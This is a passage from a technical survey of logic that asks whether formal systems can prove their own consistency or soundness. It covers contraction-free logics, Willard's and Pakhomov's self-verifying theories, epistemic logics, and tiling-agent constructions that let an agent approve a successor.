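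1. From p we get ⊠p, because the two are equivalent. C4 then gives □⊠p, and C1 turns this into □p.
2. So p implies both □p and ⊠p. By C3, p ≤ ⊠⊤.
3. Suppose the system refutes ⊠⊤, so that ⊠⊤ ≤ ⊥. Then p ≤ ⊥.
4. C1 now gives ⊠⊥ ≤ ⊠p. Since ⊠p is equivalent to p, and p ≤ ⊥, it follows that ⊠⊥ ≤ ⊥. By C2, ⊤ ≤ ⊥, so the system is inconsistent.

The proof never assumes that ⊥ implies other sentences, so it doesn't need explosion. C3 relies on contraction because it uses x twice, to derive □y and ⊠y. In a system with an implication that satisfies D1 to D3, we can define ⊠x as □(x → ⊥). We can then derive C1, C2 and C4 without contraction, but we still need contraction to derive C3.

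The proof doesn't need full contraction, though. The only sentence it uses twice is p, which is equivalent to ⊠p and therefore to a sentence that begins with a box. So the second theorem holds in any such system that allows contraction for boxed sentences, even if every other premise can be used only once. The same assumptions give a *formalised* second theorem, in which the system itself proves that if it can prove its own consistency, it is inconsistent.

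### A logic in which Löb's rule fails

Beklemishev and Shamkanov also built a system without contraction, called S, to find out whether the theorem could fail. S is a propositional logic with →, ⊥ and □ that satisfies D1 to D3 and keeps explosion. For every formula A(x) in which x occurs only inside boxes, S has a self-referential sentence, fp x.A(x), that it proves equivalent to A(fp x.A(x)). These include the sentences that Gödel's and Löb's proofs require.

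The important rule in S is the one for proving □A from boxed premises. For each premise □B, you can use either B or □B. The standard modal logic K4 allows both, which amounts to using the premise twice.

The formalised second theorem, □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥, fails in S because of this restriction. To prove □⊥ from the premise, S would have to derive ⊥ from either the opened premise or the closed one. The opened premise, □⊥ → ⊥, helps only if S can first prove □⊥ without premises, which would require a proof of ⊥. The closed premise gives no way to reach ⊥. No other cases need checking, because Beklemishev and Shamkanov show that every theorem of S has a proof that uses no lemmas.

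Löb's rule, which infers A from □A → A, fails in S for Henkin's sentence h, "this sentence is provable". S proves □h → h because h and □h are equivalent. But a proof of h without detours would have to derive h from □h, and □h from h. It would therefore contain a shorter proof of h, which would contain a shorter one still, and so on without end. So S does not prove h, whereas PA proves its Henkin sentence.

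S is a toy system with no numbers, and its □ obeys the laws of provability but is not defined in terms of proofs in S. S also has infinitely many non-equivalent Henkin sentences, because it cannot prove that fp x.□x and fp y.□y are equivalent, even though they differ only in the name of a variable.

S does not prove its own consistency, □⊥ → ⊥, because no rule leads from □⊥ to ⊥. So S is a counterexample to Löb's rule and to the formalised second theorem, but not to the second theorem itself. Ghosh (2024), in *An Exploration of Contraction Free Arithmetic*, says S does prove its own consistency, but this contradicts Beklemishev and Shamkanov's own account. S also lacks the general principle □A → A that would let an agent trust a successor. Beklemishev and Shamkanov believe they could get a true counterexample by adding an operator for reusable premises, like linear logic's "!", and another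 self-referential sentence, but they left this for future work.

### How arithmetic brings contraction back

Restall's *On Logics without Contraction* (1994) studies several theories of arithmetic that lack contraction. As Ghosh recounts, Restall showed that a lot of arithmetic survives, along with Gödel's first theorem. Whether the second theorem survives depends on whether boxed sentences can be used twice. They can in an unpublished version of PA that Beklemishev and Shamkanov mention, so the second theorem holds there. That version uses *affine* logic, which drops contraction but keeps weakening. In 2016 Beklemishev and Shamkanov wrote that logicians had no convincing example of a mathematical theory that escapes the second theorem because its logic is weak.

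Ghosh's thesis, which both of them supervised, develops such an arithmetic in detail. Contraction-Free Arithmetic (CFA) has the usual axioms for successor, addition and multiplication. Its logic treats two uses of A as a stronger premise than one, and A ⊗ A means that A is available twice. Even so, CFA proves A → (A ⊗ A) for many sentences:

- **Equations.** By induction, CFA proves that every number is either 0 or not 0. It can then prove "A or not A" for every equation A, with an "or" that allows reasoning by cases. Now take A as a premise. In the first case, the theorem "A or not A" supplies a second A. In the other case, "not A" contradicts the premise, and by explosion we can infer anything, including A ⊗ A.
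- **Bounded claims.** The same argument works for claims about all the numbers below some limit, because CFA proves "A or not A" for these as well.
- **Claims that a number exists.** Suppose some number x has a property B that involves only bounded claims. Then B(x) can be used twice, and each use shows that a number with property B exists.

The statement □φ is a claim of the last kind, since it means that some number codes a proof of φ, and checking a code is a bounded task. CFA can therefore use □φ twice, even though its logic doesn't generally allow this for premises. Ghosh leaves the full derivation of the second theorem for CFA to further work. The missing part is the derivability conditions, but an agent needs these to reason about its own proofs, so giving them up would be a poor way to save it from Löb's theorem.

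CFA also has to restrict induction, because the usual form would restore contraction for every sentence. PA's induction schema is an implication from "A(0), and A(x) → A(x + 1) for every x" to "A(x) for every x". Let B be any sentence, and let A(x) be a formula that is trivially true at 0, equivalent to B at 1, equivalent to B ⊗ B at 2, and trivially true from 3 onwards. A single B is enough to get from A(0) to A(1), or from A(1) to A(2). So B proves "A(x) → A(x + 1) for every x", and the schema then uses this step twice to give A(2), which is B ⊗ B. Ghosh concludes that CFA with this schema is PA.

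CFA instead has a rule that applies only after both A(0) and the general step have been proved as theorems. The rule is harmless because a theorem, unlike a premise, can be used as often as we like. Ghosh shows that the functions CFA can prove total, meaning that a program for them halts on every input, are exactly the primitive recursive ones. PA can prove more functions total, so CFA is strictly weaker, but CFA retains far more arithmetic than we might expect from Priest's suspicion.

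### Grishin's set theory

Set theory has a similar history. *Naive comprehension* is the principle that every property defines a set. It leads to Russell's paradox and to a version of Curry's paradox, which uses the set of all x such that if x is a member of x, then A. Vyacheslav Grishin proved in 1974 that naive comprehension is consistent in a logic without contraction.

But a set theory normally also includes *extensionality*, which states that sets with the same members are identical. Grishin (1982), in *Predicate and set-theoretic calculi based on logic without contractions*, showed that once a set theory has certain natural axioms, removing contraction makes no difference to what it can prove. As Beklemishev and Shamkanov explain, extensionality lets Grishin's theory prove contraction. The following argument shows how this can happen:

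1. An equation can be used twice. Start with two copies of the theorem s = s, and use s = t once to replace the second s in both copies with t. This gives two copies of s = t.
2. For any sentence A, let a be the set of all x such that A, and let u be the set of all x such that x = x. If A holds, a and u have the same members, so a = u by extensionality.
3. Conversely, a = u implies A, because everything is a member of u and would then be a member of a.
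4. So A gives a = u, which can be used twice, and each use gives A.

With contraction restored, naive comprehension again proves every sentence. In set theory, a principle about when sets are equal restores contraction, and in arithmetic induction does, although neither principle seems to concern how often a premise can be used.

### Truth and ω-inconsistency

A contraction-free logic can still be useful to an agent if the arithmetic stays classical and only sentences about truth behave differently. The agent could then say "everything my successor proves is true" in its own language. The best-studied candidate is Jan Łukasiewicz's infinitely valued logic, in which a sentence can have any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). If A has value a and B has value b, then A → B has value 1 when a ≤ b, and 1 − a + b otherwise. Suppose A has value ½ and B has value 0. Then A → B has value ½, and A →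 (A → B) has value 1, so contraction fails.

Restall (1995), in *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic*, proved that PA in this logic collapses into classical PA. The reason is similar to the one for CFA. If "A or not A" is fully true for every equation, then every equation has the value 0 or 1, and so does every sentence built from equations. A truth predicate, however, can take intermediate values. For example, the liar sentence gets the value ½.

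A finite number of truth values would not be enough to block Curry's paradox. Bacon (2011) explains in *Curry's paradox and ω-inconsistency* that with three values, three uses of a premise reduce to two, so a longer version of Curry's sentence again proves everything. With four values, an even longer version does the same. Restall notes in *How to be really contraction free* that in many finitely valued logics we can define a second conditional that does obey contraction, which brings the paradox back.

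*The liar paradox and fuzzy logic* (Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson, 2000) showed that, with infinitely many truth values, PA can have a truth predicate that satisfies the T-schema for all sentences. Clemens (2008) outlines the proof in *Minutes*, from a seminar at the University of Connecticut. A contradiction would use only finitely many instances of the T-schema, for sentences B₁ to Bₙ. Any choice of values for True(B₁) to True(Bₙ) determines the values of B₁ to Bₙ over the ordinary natural numbers, and these values change continuously with the choice. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, some choice gives each Bᵢ the same value as True(Bᵢ), so all these instances hold together.

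The resulting theory is consistent but *ω-inconsistent*. A theory is ω-inconsistent if, for some property, it proves that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on for each particular number, but also proves that some number lacks it. If the property is "the program is safe at step n", the theory proves that the program is safe at step 0, step 1 and every other particular step, but also that it is unsafe at some step. No contradiction follows, because a proof can use the safety results for only finitely many steps. But an agent that checked steps one at a time would approve each one, even though its own theory proves that some step is unsafe.

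Restall first proved this using models. Bacon later derived it directly, using a sentence γ that means "for some n, n copies of γ together imply a contradiction".

1. If γ, then for some n, n copies of γ imply a contradiction. This follows from what γ means.
2. So there is some n such that if γ, then n copies of γ imply a contradiction.
3. For that n, n + 1 copies of γ imply a contradiction. So γ is a theorem.
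4. A theorem can be used any number of times. So for each particular n, the theory proves n copies of γ. But γ itself means that for some n, these copies imply a contradiction.

No step uses contraction. Bacon blames step 2, which goes from "if A, then some n has property B" to "there is some n such that if A, then n has property B". Łukasiewicz's logic allows this inference, but Bacon describes two slightly weaker logics that don't. He leaves open whether either can support a truth predicate over the ordinary numbers.

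The problem does not affect every safety claim. Hájek and colleagues' proof interprets arithmetic over the ordinary natural numbers, so any theorem of their theory that doesn't use the truth predicate is true. For example, if the theory proves that a program never writes outside its memory, then the program never does. But to trust a successor, an agent needs to prove that each of the successor's conclusions is true. That claim uses the truth predicate, so the proof doesn't guarantee that it is true whenever the theory proves it. Clemens reports that the theory becomes inconsistent if the truth predicate must also satisfy general axioms for negation and the other connectives, such as "not-A is true if and only if A is not true".

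Classical theories of truth can have the same defect. Vann McGee showed in 1985 that a broad family of them is ω-inconsistent, and *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* (2017) derives his result from Löb's theorem. The derivation replaces □ with a predicate for sentences that stay true however many times we put "it is true that" in front of them.

*Infinitesimally False*, an online essay partly motivated by the problem of interpreting what an AI system is thinking about, proposes adding more truth values. If n ranges only over the ordinary whole numbers, no real number can be the value of γ. If γ had the value 1, any number of copies would also have the value 1, and γ would be false. If it had the value 0.99, each further copy would lower the value by 0.01, so 100 copies would have the value 0 and γ would have to be fully true. The essay therefore gives γ a value infinitely close to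 1 and lets "for some n" range up to an infinitely large number. It concedes that the result may be a series of theories, each able to define truth only for the smaller ones, rather than one theory that contains its own truth predicate.

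## Keeping classical logic and weakening the arithmetic

A theory can keep all of classical logic and still prove a natural statement of its own consistency if it contains too little arithmetic for Gödel's second theorem to apply. Dan Willard, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Albany, began publishing such *self-verifying* theories in 1993. They can prove the same kinds of general law as PA, but most of them cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

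An operation is *total* in a theory if the theory proves that it gives a result for every input. Multiplication is total in PA, but a theory can instead treat it as a relation, as the weak theory R~ does.

### What a theory loses without fast growth

Willard (2013), in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*, compares what happens when we start from 2 and keep doubling with what happens when we keep squaring:

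| Steps | Doubling gives | Binary digits | Squaring gives | Binary digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 5 | 256 | 9 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 12 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 1,025 |
| 100 | 2¹⁰¹ | 102 | 2^(2¹⁰⁰) | about 10³⁰ |

A theory in which doubling is total but squaring is not can still prove that 2¹⁰²⁴ exists, by doubling about a thousand times. With total squaring, ten steps are enough. For 2^(2¹⁰⁰), squaring takes a hundred steps and doubling takes about 10³⁰, which is too many to write down. The weaker theory can prove that each particular number has a square, but not that every number does. If even successor is not total, a theory may prove that each particular number exists but not that every number has a successor.

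Willard suggests that engineers can do without such growth because, by his count, about 100 squarings produce a number with more binary digits than the universe has atoms. With the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰ atoms, it actually takes about 266 squarings, but his point still holds.

### Willard's construction

Most textbooks use *Hilbert-style* proofs, in which modus ponens lets us prove a lemma and then use it. A *semantic tableau* has no modus ponens. To prove A, we assume "not A" together with some axioms and break these sentences into simpler parts. When a sentence has the form "B or C", the tableau splits into two branches. The proof is complete when every branch contains a contradiction.

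Hilbert-style and tableau methods prove the same theorems, but a tableau proof can be enormously longer because it cannot use lemmas. So a theory has a Hilbert-style proof of a contradiction exactly when it has a tableau proof of one, but a weak theory may be able to rule out only the tableau proof.

Willard's best-known systems use tableau proofs. He builds them in five steps:

1. The language starts with functions whose result is never larger than the largest input, such as subtraction (which gives 0 when the result would be negative), division rounded down, and logarithm.
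2. Multiplication becomes a relation, which he defines using subtraction and division. For x and y above 0, x × y = z means that z ÷ x = y and (z − 1) ÷ x < y. So 3 × 4 = 12, because 12 ÷ 3 is 4 and 11 ÷ 3 rounds down to 3. But 3 × 4 is not 13, because 12 ÷ 3 is already 4. The theory can state that if x × y = z then y × x = z, without stating that z exists.
3. Addition and doubling are total functions, so the theory has a short name for every number. Eleven, for example, is 1 + 2(1 + 2(2(1))). A finite list of further axioms settles every calculation with a fixed bound.
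4. The theory takes over theorems from a stronger theory, such as PA. A Π₁ sentence states that every number has some mechanically checkable property, as in "at no step does the program write outside its own memory". For each Π₁ sentence Φ, there is an axiom "if Φ has a proof in PA, then Φ".
5. The last axiom refers to itself. It states that no Π₁ sentence and its negation both have tableau proofs from the axioms in steps 3 and 4 together with this axiom.

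The diagonal lemma makes the last axiom easy to write, but by Gödel's second theorem, adding such an axiom to a theory as strong as PA makes the theory inconsistent. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, notes that most logicians avoided such axioms because Stephen Kleene and others had warned of this problem.

Willard's main theorem is that his systems are consistent as long as the axioms of the stronger theory are true of the natural numbers. The idea is easiest to see with his 1993 axiom, which states only that 0 = 1 has no tableau proof. Roughly, the argument is as follows:

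1. Suppose 0 = 1 has a tableau proof, and let p be the smallest code of such a proof.
2. The proof applies general axioms to particular numbers, which it reaches by adding and doubling. With k steps it reaches numbers up to about 2^k. Writing down k steps takes more than k binary digits, so all these numbers are smaller than p.
3. The consistency axiom is true for all numbers smaller than p, because p is the smallest counterexample. The other axioms are true for all numbers.
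4. So the proof uses only true instances of the axioms. A tableau cannot derive 0 = 1 from true sentences, so there is no such p.

If the proof could also square numbers, it would reach 2¹⁰²⁴ in ten steps. A short proof could then apply the consistency axiom to numbers much larger than its own code, where the axiom might be false, and step 2 of the argument would fail.

The construction has the drawback of taking infinitely many axioms from PA. Willard later reduced these to a finite number. For each Π₁ theorem of PA, the finite system proves a coded counterpart, but it may not be able to prove that the two are equivalent, although PA can.

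### Where Gödel's argument needs growth

The derivability conditions require a theory to prove that certain large numbers exist. D2 depends on joining a proof of φ → χ to a proof of φ, which adds their lengths and so roughly multiplies their codes. A theory that cannot prove multiplication is total may be unable to prove that the combined code exists. Tableau proofs cannot be joined this way because they lack modus ponens. The argument would have to be rebuilt without the lemma φ, which might make it enormously longer. D3 requires a proof that checks another proof line by line, and the checking proof's code is usually larger still.

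A theory that fails the derivability conditions may still be unable to prove its own consistency. In 1976 Amala Bezboruah and John Shepherdson showed this for Robinson's Q, which cannot even prove that x + y = y + x, let alone D2 and D3.

Bezboruah and Shepherdson proved a much stronger result about a toy theory whose only sentences are ⊥ and ⊥ → ⊥, as Visser (2026) explains in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*. The theory's only axiom is ⊥ → ⊥ and its only rule is modus ponens, so it obviously never proves ⊥. But PA⁻, the algebraic laws of the natural numbers without induction, does not prove even this theory consistent, at least with the way Bezboruah and Shepherdson coded sequences.

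To show this, they built a model of PA⁻ with infinitely large numbers, in which one number codes an infinitely long "proof" of ⊥. The "proof" begins with an endless run of ⊥ → ⊥ and ends with an endless run of ⊥ that has no first member. Every ⊥ follows by modus ponens from an earlier ⊥ and ⊥ → ⊥, so every line is justified. An arithmetic with enough induction rules out such a list, because some line would have to be the first ⊥.

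Georg Kreisel objected that in a theory as weak as Q the usual consistency sentence doesn't mean that Q is consistent, because Q cannot prove basic facts about proofs. Bezboruah and Shepherdson accepted this and presented their result as a technical challenge. Visser rejects the objection because the sentence is about the natural numbers, and he sees no reason why its meaning should change with the theory used to prove it. When mathematicians ask whether they can prove a theorem of set theory without the axiom of choice, nobody objects that the theorem would then mean something else. Kreisel's objection would also apply to the consistency sentences of self-verifying theories, and Visser's reply answers it there too.

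### The boundary

In 1985 Pavel Pudlák applied Gödel's argument to Q. In Visser's formulation, no consistent theory with listable axioms can interpret Q together with the theory's own consistency statement. One theory *interprets* another if the other's sentences can be translated so that the first theory proves all the translated axioms.

Pudlák's method uses *cuts*. A cut is a property J that a theory can define, where the theory proves that 0 has J, that x + 1 has J whenever x does, and that every number below a number with J also has J. Without induction, the theory may be unable to conclude that every number has J. But using a technique due to Robert Solovay, it can define a more demanding property J′, which x has if y + x has J for every y that has J. If x and z both have J′, so does x + z, because for any y that has J, y + x has J, and therefore (y + x) + z does too.

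So the numbers with J′ are closed under addition. A similar step gives a property whose numbers are closed under multiplication, and further steps give one whose numbers satisfy a theory strong enough for Gödel's proof. If Q proved that no number codes a contradiction, it would also prove that no number with this last property does. Gödel's argument would then apply to these numbers and show that Q is inconsistent.

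Solovay extended the result to theories in which only successor is total. Such a theory must prove that 0 is not a successor and that different numbers have different successors. It may treat addition and multiplication as relations, provided they obey the usual identity, associative, commutative and distributive laws. No consistent theory of this kind proves its own Hilbert-style consistency. Solovay never published a proof. According to Willard, he shared the result privately in 1994, combining Pudlák's theorem with methods of Edward Nelson and of Alex Wilkie and Jeff Paris, and several logicians have since published closely related results.

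The table gives the known boundary for natural theories of arithmetic. Σ₁ sentences are again claims such as "this program halts", and a Π₂ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that …". A Σ₂ sentence is equivalent to the negation of a Π₂ sentence.

| Total operations | Proofs covered by the consistency statement | Is self-verification possible? | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hilbert-style | Yes | Willard |
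| Successor | Hilbert-style | No | Pudlák, Solovay |
| Successor, addition | Tableau, with lemmas up to Π₁ or Σ₁ | Yes | Willard |
| Successor, addition | Tableau, with lemmas up to Π₂ or Σ₂ | No | Willard |
| Successor, addition, multiplication | Tableau, without lemmas | No | Willard, strengthening results of Adamowicz and Zbierski |

Willard shows why Π₂ lemmas make a difference. "Every number can be doubled" is a Π₂ sentence. Applying it twice proves that every number can be multiplied by 4. Applying that lemma twice gives multiplication by 16, then 256, and so on. Each lemma follows from the previous one in the same small number of steps. Ten lemmas after the first, the theory has proved that 2¹⁰²⁴ exists. So a theory with total addition and Π₂ lemmas can reach large numbers as fast as one that can square.

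The boundary can also depend on what counts as an axiom. A tableau can prove every instance of "A or not A" as a theorem. But *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard, 2020) shows that self-verification becomes impossible if tableaux may use all these instances as axioms. With "A or not A" as an axiom, a tableau can split into a branch with A and a branch with "not A". We can close the second branch by proving A, and then use A in the first. The axioms therefore let proofs use lemmas of any complexity again.

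A similar effect occurs with Herbrand proofs, which also don't use lemmas but can be exponentially longer than tableaux. Willard found theories that prove, rather than assume, that multiplication is total, and that also prove their own Herbrand consistency. A Herbrand proof cannot use the totality theorem as an intermediate step, so it gains no extra growth from it. Willard announced in a talk, *A Counter-Intuitive Incompleteness Property of the Axiom System IΣ0*, that two logically equivalent axiom systems for the same fragment of PA have opposite incompleteness properties. A designer who switches to an equivalent set of axioms could therefore lose self-verification, even though the theorems stay the same.

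Theories above the boundary can sometimes prove a more limited claim about their own consistency. As Willard recounts, Pudlák showed that essentially every theory with finitely many axioms can define a cut and prove that no number in it codes a tableau proof of a contradiction from the theory. The cut contains every ordinary number, but the theory cannot prove that it contains all numbers. No consistent extension of Q can prove even this limited claim for Hilbert-style proofs.

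### Theories without a next number

A theory that proves its own Hilbert-style consistency cannot treat successor as a total function, so it needs another way to name the numbers. In *On How the Introducing of a New θ Function Symbol*, Willard (2016) describes one of his earlier systems, which has a separate constant for every power of 2. It names the other numbers by subtraction, so 11 is 16 − 4 − 1. Each proof uses only finitely many constants, so no proof can show that there is no largest number.

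Willard considered the infinite list of constants a defect and proposed a system that builds every number from 0, 1 and 2 with a new function, θ. That system still cannot prove successor total, and its consistency depends on a conjecture that he considers almost certain but has not proved.

Pakhomov (2019), in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*, avoids a self-referential axiom altogether. He uses the levels of the standard hierarchy of sets. Level 0 is empty, and each later level consists of all sets whose members come from the level before, so the first levels have 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 members. His theory H has three kinds of axiom:

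- Sets with the same members are identical.
- For any set and any property that the language can express, the members with that property form a set.
- A function V̄ assigns to each set x the lowest level that contains all of x's members.

The theory H<ω adds an axiom for each natural number stating that that number exists, where 0 is the empty set and each number is the set of all smaller numbers.

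No axiom of H<ω guarantees that every set belongs to a larger set, so the theory cannot prove that successor is total, meaning that every number has a successor. Suppose it could. The proof would use only finitely many axioms, so there would be a largest number n mentioned in them. Those axioms are all true in level n + 1, where the numbers are 0, 1, …, n. But n has no successor there, so the proof would have derived a false conclusion from true axioms.

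The same finite levels help to prove the theory consistent. Let T(n) be the number of members of level n, so that T(n + 1) is 2 to the power T(n). Pakhomov works first in elementary arithmetic (EA), a fragment of PA in which exponentiation is total but which cannot prove that T(n) exists for every n. The argument in EA runs as follows:

1. Suppose p codes a proof of a contradiction in H<ω, and suppose T(p) exists.
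2. Let n be the largest number whose existence the proof takes as an axiom. Since a proof's code is much larger than the numbers it mentions, level n + 1 has at most T(p) members. So EA can code the whole level as a finite model.
3. The axioms in the proof are true in this model. EA goes through the proof line by line and shows by induction that each line is true there too.
4. But the last line states that something is not identical to itself, which is false in every model. So if T(p) exists, p does not code a contradiction.

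Pakhomov then transfers this result to H. If a number p exists in H, so does level p, V̄(p), which has T(p) members. The numbers in H therefore behave like the numbers p in EA for which T(p) exists, and H proves that none of them codes a contradiction in H<ω. He proves the exact correspondence for a higher-order version of H and sketches the changes needed for H itself.

This doesn't conflict with Pudlák's theorem, because H<ω cannot interpret Q. Any finite set of H<ω's axioms has a finite model, whereas Q has finitely many axioms and only infinite models. Pakhomov says that Willard's theories are not completely natural because some of their axioms are constructed using the diagonal lemma. The survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) calls Pakhomov's example more natural.

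However, a theory's weakness does not guarantee that it can prove its own consistency. Robinson's very weak theory R and H<ω can each interpret the other, so by that measure they are equally strong. But R does not prove its own consistency when we code proofs as Bezboruah and Shepherdson did.

### Confidence for thinking machines

Willard believed that his systems would matter for computers. He conjectured that people could not motivate themselves to think without some instinctive confidence in their own consistency. In *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, Willard (2018) extends this to any "Thinking Being, whether computerized or human", which he says could not otherwise fully explain why its own thinking is worth studying. He concedes that his systems cannot give short proofs that numbers such as 2^(2¹⁰⁰) exist, but argues that practical problems, including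 global warming, do not require such proofs.

Willard also argues that losing total multiplication matters less in engineering than in pure mathematics. He shows that his systems can prove that floating-point multiplication, which rounds its result, is total. They can also handle exact multiplication with two total functions, one for each half of the product's digits. In decimal notation, the functions would return 98 and 01 for 99 × 99 = 9801. These results don't establish how much software a verifier could check with such arithmetic.

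The claim about motivation is the weakest part of Willard's case. He gives no psychological evidence for it, and a proof checker runs equally well whether or not its axioms include a statement of its consistency.

Even if a machine did need such confidence, it is easy to supply. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) remarks that "we would not gain much from a theory that proves its own consistency". Willard's systems include their own consistency as an axiom, but PA with the corresponding axiom is inconsistent. His systems differ in that he proves, from outside them, that they are consistent. They also assume that PA is consistent. One of the axioms they take over from PA is "if 0 = 1 has a proof in PA, then 0 = 1", and since 0 ≠ 1, PA has no such proof.

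Pakhomov's theory proves its own consistency, so the complaint about assuming consistency doesn't apply. But it can do this only because the axioms used in any one proof are true in some finite model. Few people would have doubted the consistency of such a theory even without the proof.

To approve a successor, an agent needs the principle "if Φ has a proof, then Φ" as well as consistency. Some versions of Willard's tableau systems prove this principle for every Σ₁ sentence Φ. But safety claims are typically Π₁, and Willard shows that essentially no theory weaker than PA can prove the principle for all Π₁ sentences.

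His systems prove a restricted version instead. If "the program is safe at every step" has a proof, then the program is safe at every step whose number has a square. Every natural number has a square, but the systems cannot prove this. They can prove that one million has a square, so they can conclude that a program with such a proof is safe at step one million. The same reasoning works for any other particular step, but it doesn't let them conclude that the program is safe at every step.

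## Keeping the logic and weakening what the agent believes about itself

Willard's systems keep classical logic but give up much of arithmetic. An agent can also keep both and trust its own reasoning less. The Löbian obstacle arises because the agent wants to prove "if φ has a proof, then φ" for every φ. It might instead trust a weaker theory, limit its trust to a certain number of steps, or accept a high probability instead of a proof.

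### Logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers and computer scientists often use modal logics to describe agents, writing Kφ for "the agent knows φ" and Bφ for "the agent believes φ". Ahrenbach (2024) argues in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that the most popular of these logics become inconsistent once the agent can consider sentences about its own knowledge or beliefs.

All of them include *distribution* (if the agent knows φ → χ and knows φ, it knows χ) and *necessitation* (the agent knows every theorem of the logic). These correspond to the derivability conditions D2 and D1, respectively. The counterpart of D3 is *positive introspection*, Kφ → KKφ. These three principles, together with the self-referential sentence in Löb's proof, give Löb's theorem for both knowledge and belief.

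| Logic | Describes | Further principles |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | knowledge | truth (Kφ → φ), positive introspection |
| S5 | knowledge | truth, negative introspection (if the agent doesn't know φ, it knows that it doesn't) |
| KD45 | belief | consistency (the agent never believes a contradiction), positive and negative introspection |

S5 doesn't list positive introspection as an axiom, but it follows from the other two principles. In S4 and S5, Kφ → φ is an axiom, so by necessitation the agent knows it. By Löb's theorem the agent then knows every sentence φ, and by the same axiom every sentence is true. KD45 has no truth axiom, but its consistency axiom amounts to B⊥ → ⊥. The agent believes this axiom, so by Löb's theorem it believes ⊥, which contradicts the axiom.

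A defender of these logics could ban self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach objects that people reason about such sentences all the time, and that game theorists use one when they define common knowledge as "φ, and everybody knows this sentence".

His two replacements, LSED-R and LSED-S, drop positive and negative introspection for both knowledge and belief. They still require knowledge to be true and beliefs to be consistent, and they add that the agent believes whatever it knows. In LSED-R, the agent believes φ only if it doesn't believe that it fails to know φ. LSED-S requires only that it doesn't *know* that it fails to know φ. In both logics, an agent can believe φ without believing that it does, and it can't generally conclude that its beliefs amount to knowledge.

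Ahrenbach uses small possible-worlds models to show that positive introspection and Löb's theorem fail for belief in LSED-R. These models don't establish that his logics are consistent with self-reference, and the logics become inconsistent when they include a sentence δ equivalent to "the agent does not know δ".

1. Suppose the agent knows δ. By the truth axiom, δ holds, so the agent doesn't know δ. This is a contradiction, so "the agent does not know δ" is a theorem.
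2. That theorem is equivalent to δ, so δ is a theorem too.
3. By necessitation, the agent knows δ, which contradicts step 1.

This is the *knower paradox*, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. It doesn't use introspection, so dropping introspection doesn't block it. Ahrenbach's models avoid the paradox because none of them can contain a sentence like δ. If δ were false at some world, the agent would know δ there, and the truth axiom would make δ true there. So δ would be true at every world, and the agent would know it at every world, which would make it false.

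Giving up the truth axiom as well wouldn't help. The remaining axioms of both systems imply that if the agent knows φ, it doesn't know that it fails to know φ. When φ is δ, "it fails to know δ" is equivalent to δ, so knowing δ implies not knowing δ. Steps 2 and 3 then follow as before. Ahrenbach's logics, too, fail his own standard that a logic for reflective agents must handle self-reference.

If an agent acts on proofs, so that "believes φ" means "has a proof of φ in T", then positive introspection is the derivability condition D3. D3 holds for any T with enough arithmetic, so the designer can't remove it by choosing different axioms for the belief operator B.

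Ahrenbach also mentions the opposite choice of keeping introspection and Löb's theorem but giving up the truth axiom. The logician Raymond Smullyan called such agents *modest*, because they believe "if I believe p, then p is true" only when they already believe p. Provability in PA works this way. Andrew Critch and others have used Löb's theorem to design programs that read each other's source code and cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. But a modest agent still lacks the general principle that whatever it believes is true, which it needs to approve a successor.

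### Trusting a weaker theory

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's simplest partial solution is a sequence of theories that starts with PA at level 0. Each higher level contains the one below it and adds, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if φ has a proof at the level below, then φ". If PA is sound, so is every level.

An agent at level 10 can approve a successor at level 9, which can approve one at level 8, and so on. The tenth successor reasons in PA and can't approve anyone. Logicians can add infinite levels, numbered by ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the line of successors still ends.

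Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe two endless sequences of agents. Each agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. One way to build such a sequence uses theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Each Tₙ consists of PA and, for every sentence φ, this axiom:

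"If no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, φ."

If ZFC is consistent, Tₙ can check the numbers up to n, find no contradiction and conclude that everything Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. So an agent using T₀ can approve a successor using T₁, and so on indefinitely.

The theories are consistent if ZFC is. The proof starts inside ZFC, with the assumption that ZFC is inconsistent and that its first contradiction is at k. From Tₖ onwards the condition in the axiom is false, so the axiom is trivially true and the theories are sound. The axiom of Tₖ₋₁ states that Tₖ is trustworthy, which is true because Tₖ is sound, so Tₖ₋₁ is sound too. The same argument applies at each step down to T₀. ZFC therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Suppose T₀ were in fact inconsistent. ZFC could verify the contradiction in T₀ by calculation, and would therefore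 prove that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent.

The drawback is that every Tₙ proves a false statement, that ZFC is inconsistent. To see why, suppose we add "ZFC is consistent" to each theory. The condition in the axiom then always holds, so each enlarged theory proves that the next one is consistent. Now take PA, "ZFC is consistent" and "some enlarged theory is consistent" together. If some enlarged theory is consistent, then because it proves all three, they are consistent with one another. The three together can carry out this argument, so they prove their own consistency and, by the second theorem, are inconsistent. Every enlarged theory proves all three, so every enlarged theory is inconsistent too. Since adding "ZFC is consistent" to Tₙ produces a contradiction, Tₙ already proves that ZFC is inconsistent.

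An agent using these theories would expect a search for a contradiction in ZFC to succeed eventually, although no number it checked would encode one. Because the theories are consistent, the agent could still rely on its proofs that a program never does something harmful, but not on its proofs that a program eventually halts.

### An unspecified number of steps

The other construction, *parametric polymorphism*, lets every agent use the same theory. The discussion of a 2014 forum post, *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, credits the original version to Fallenstein. A simple form follows.

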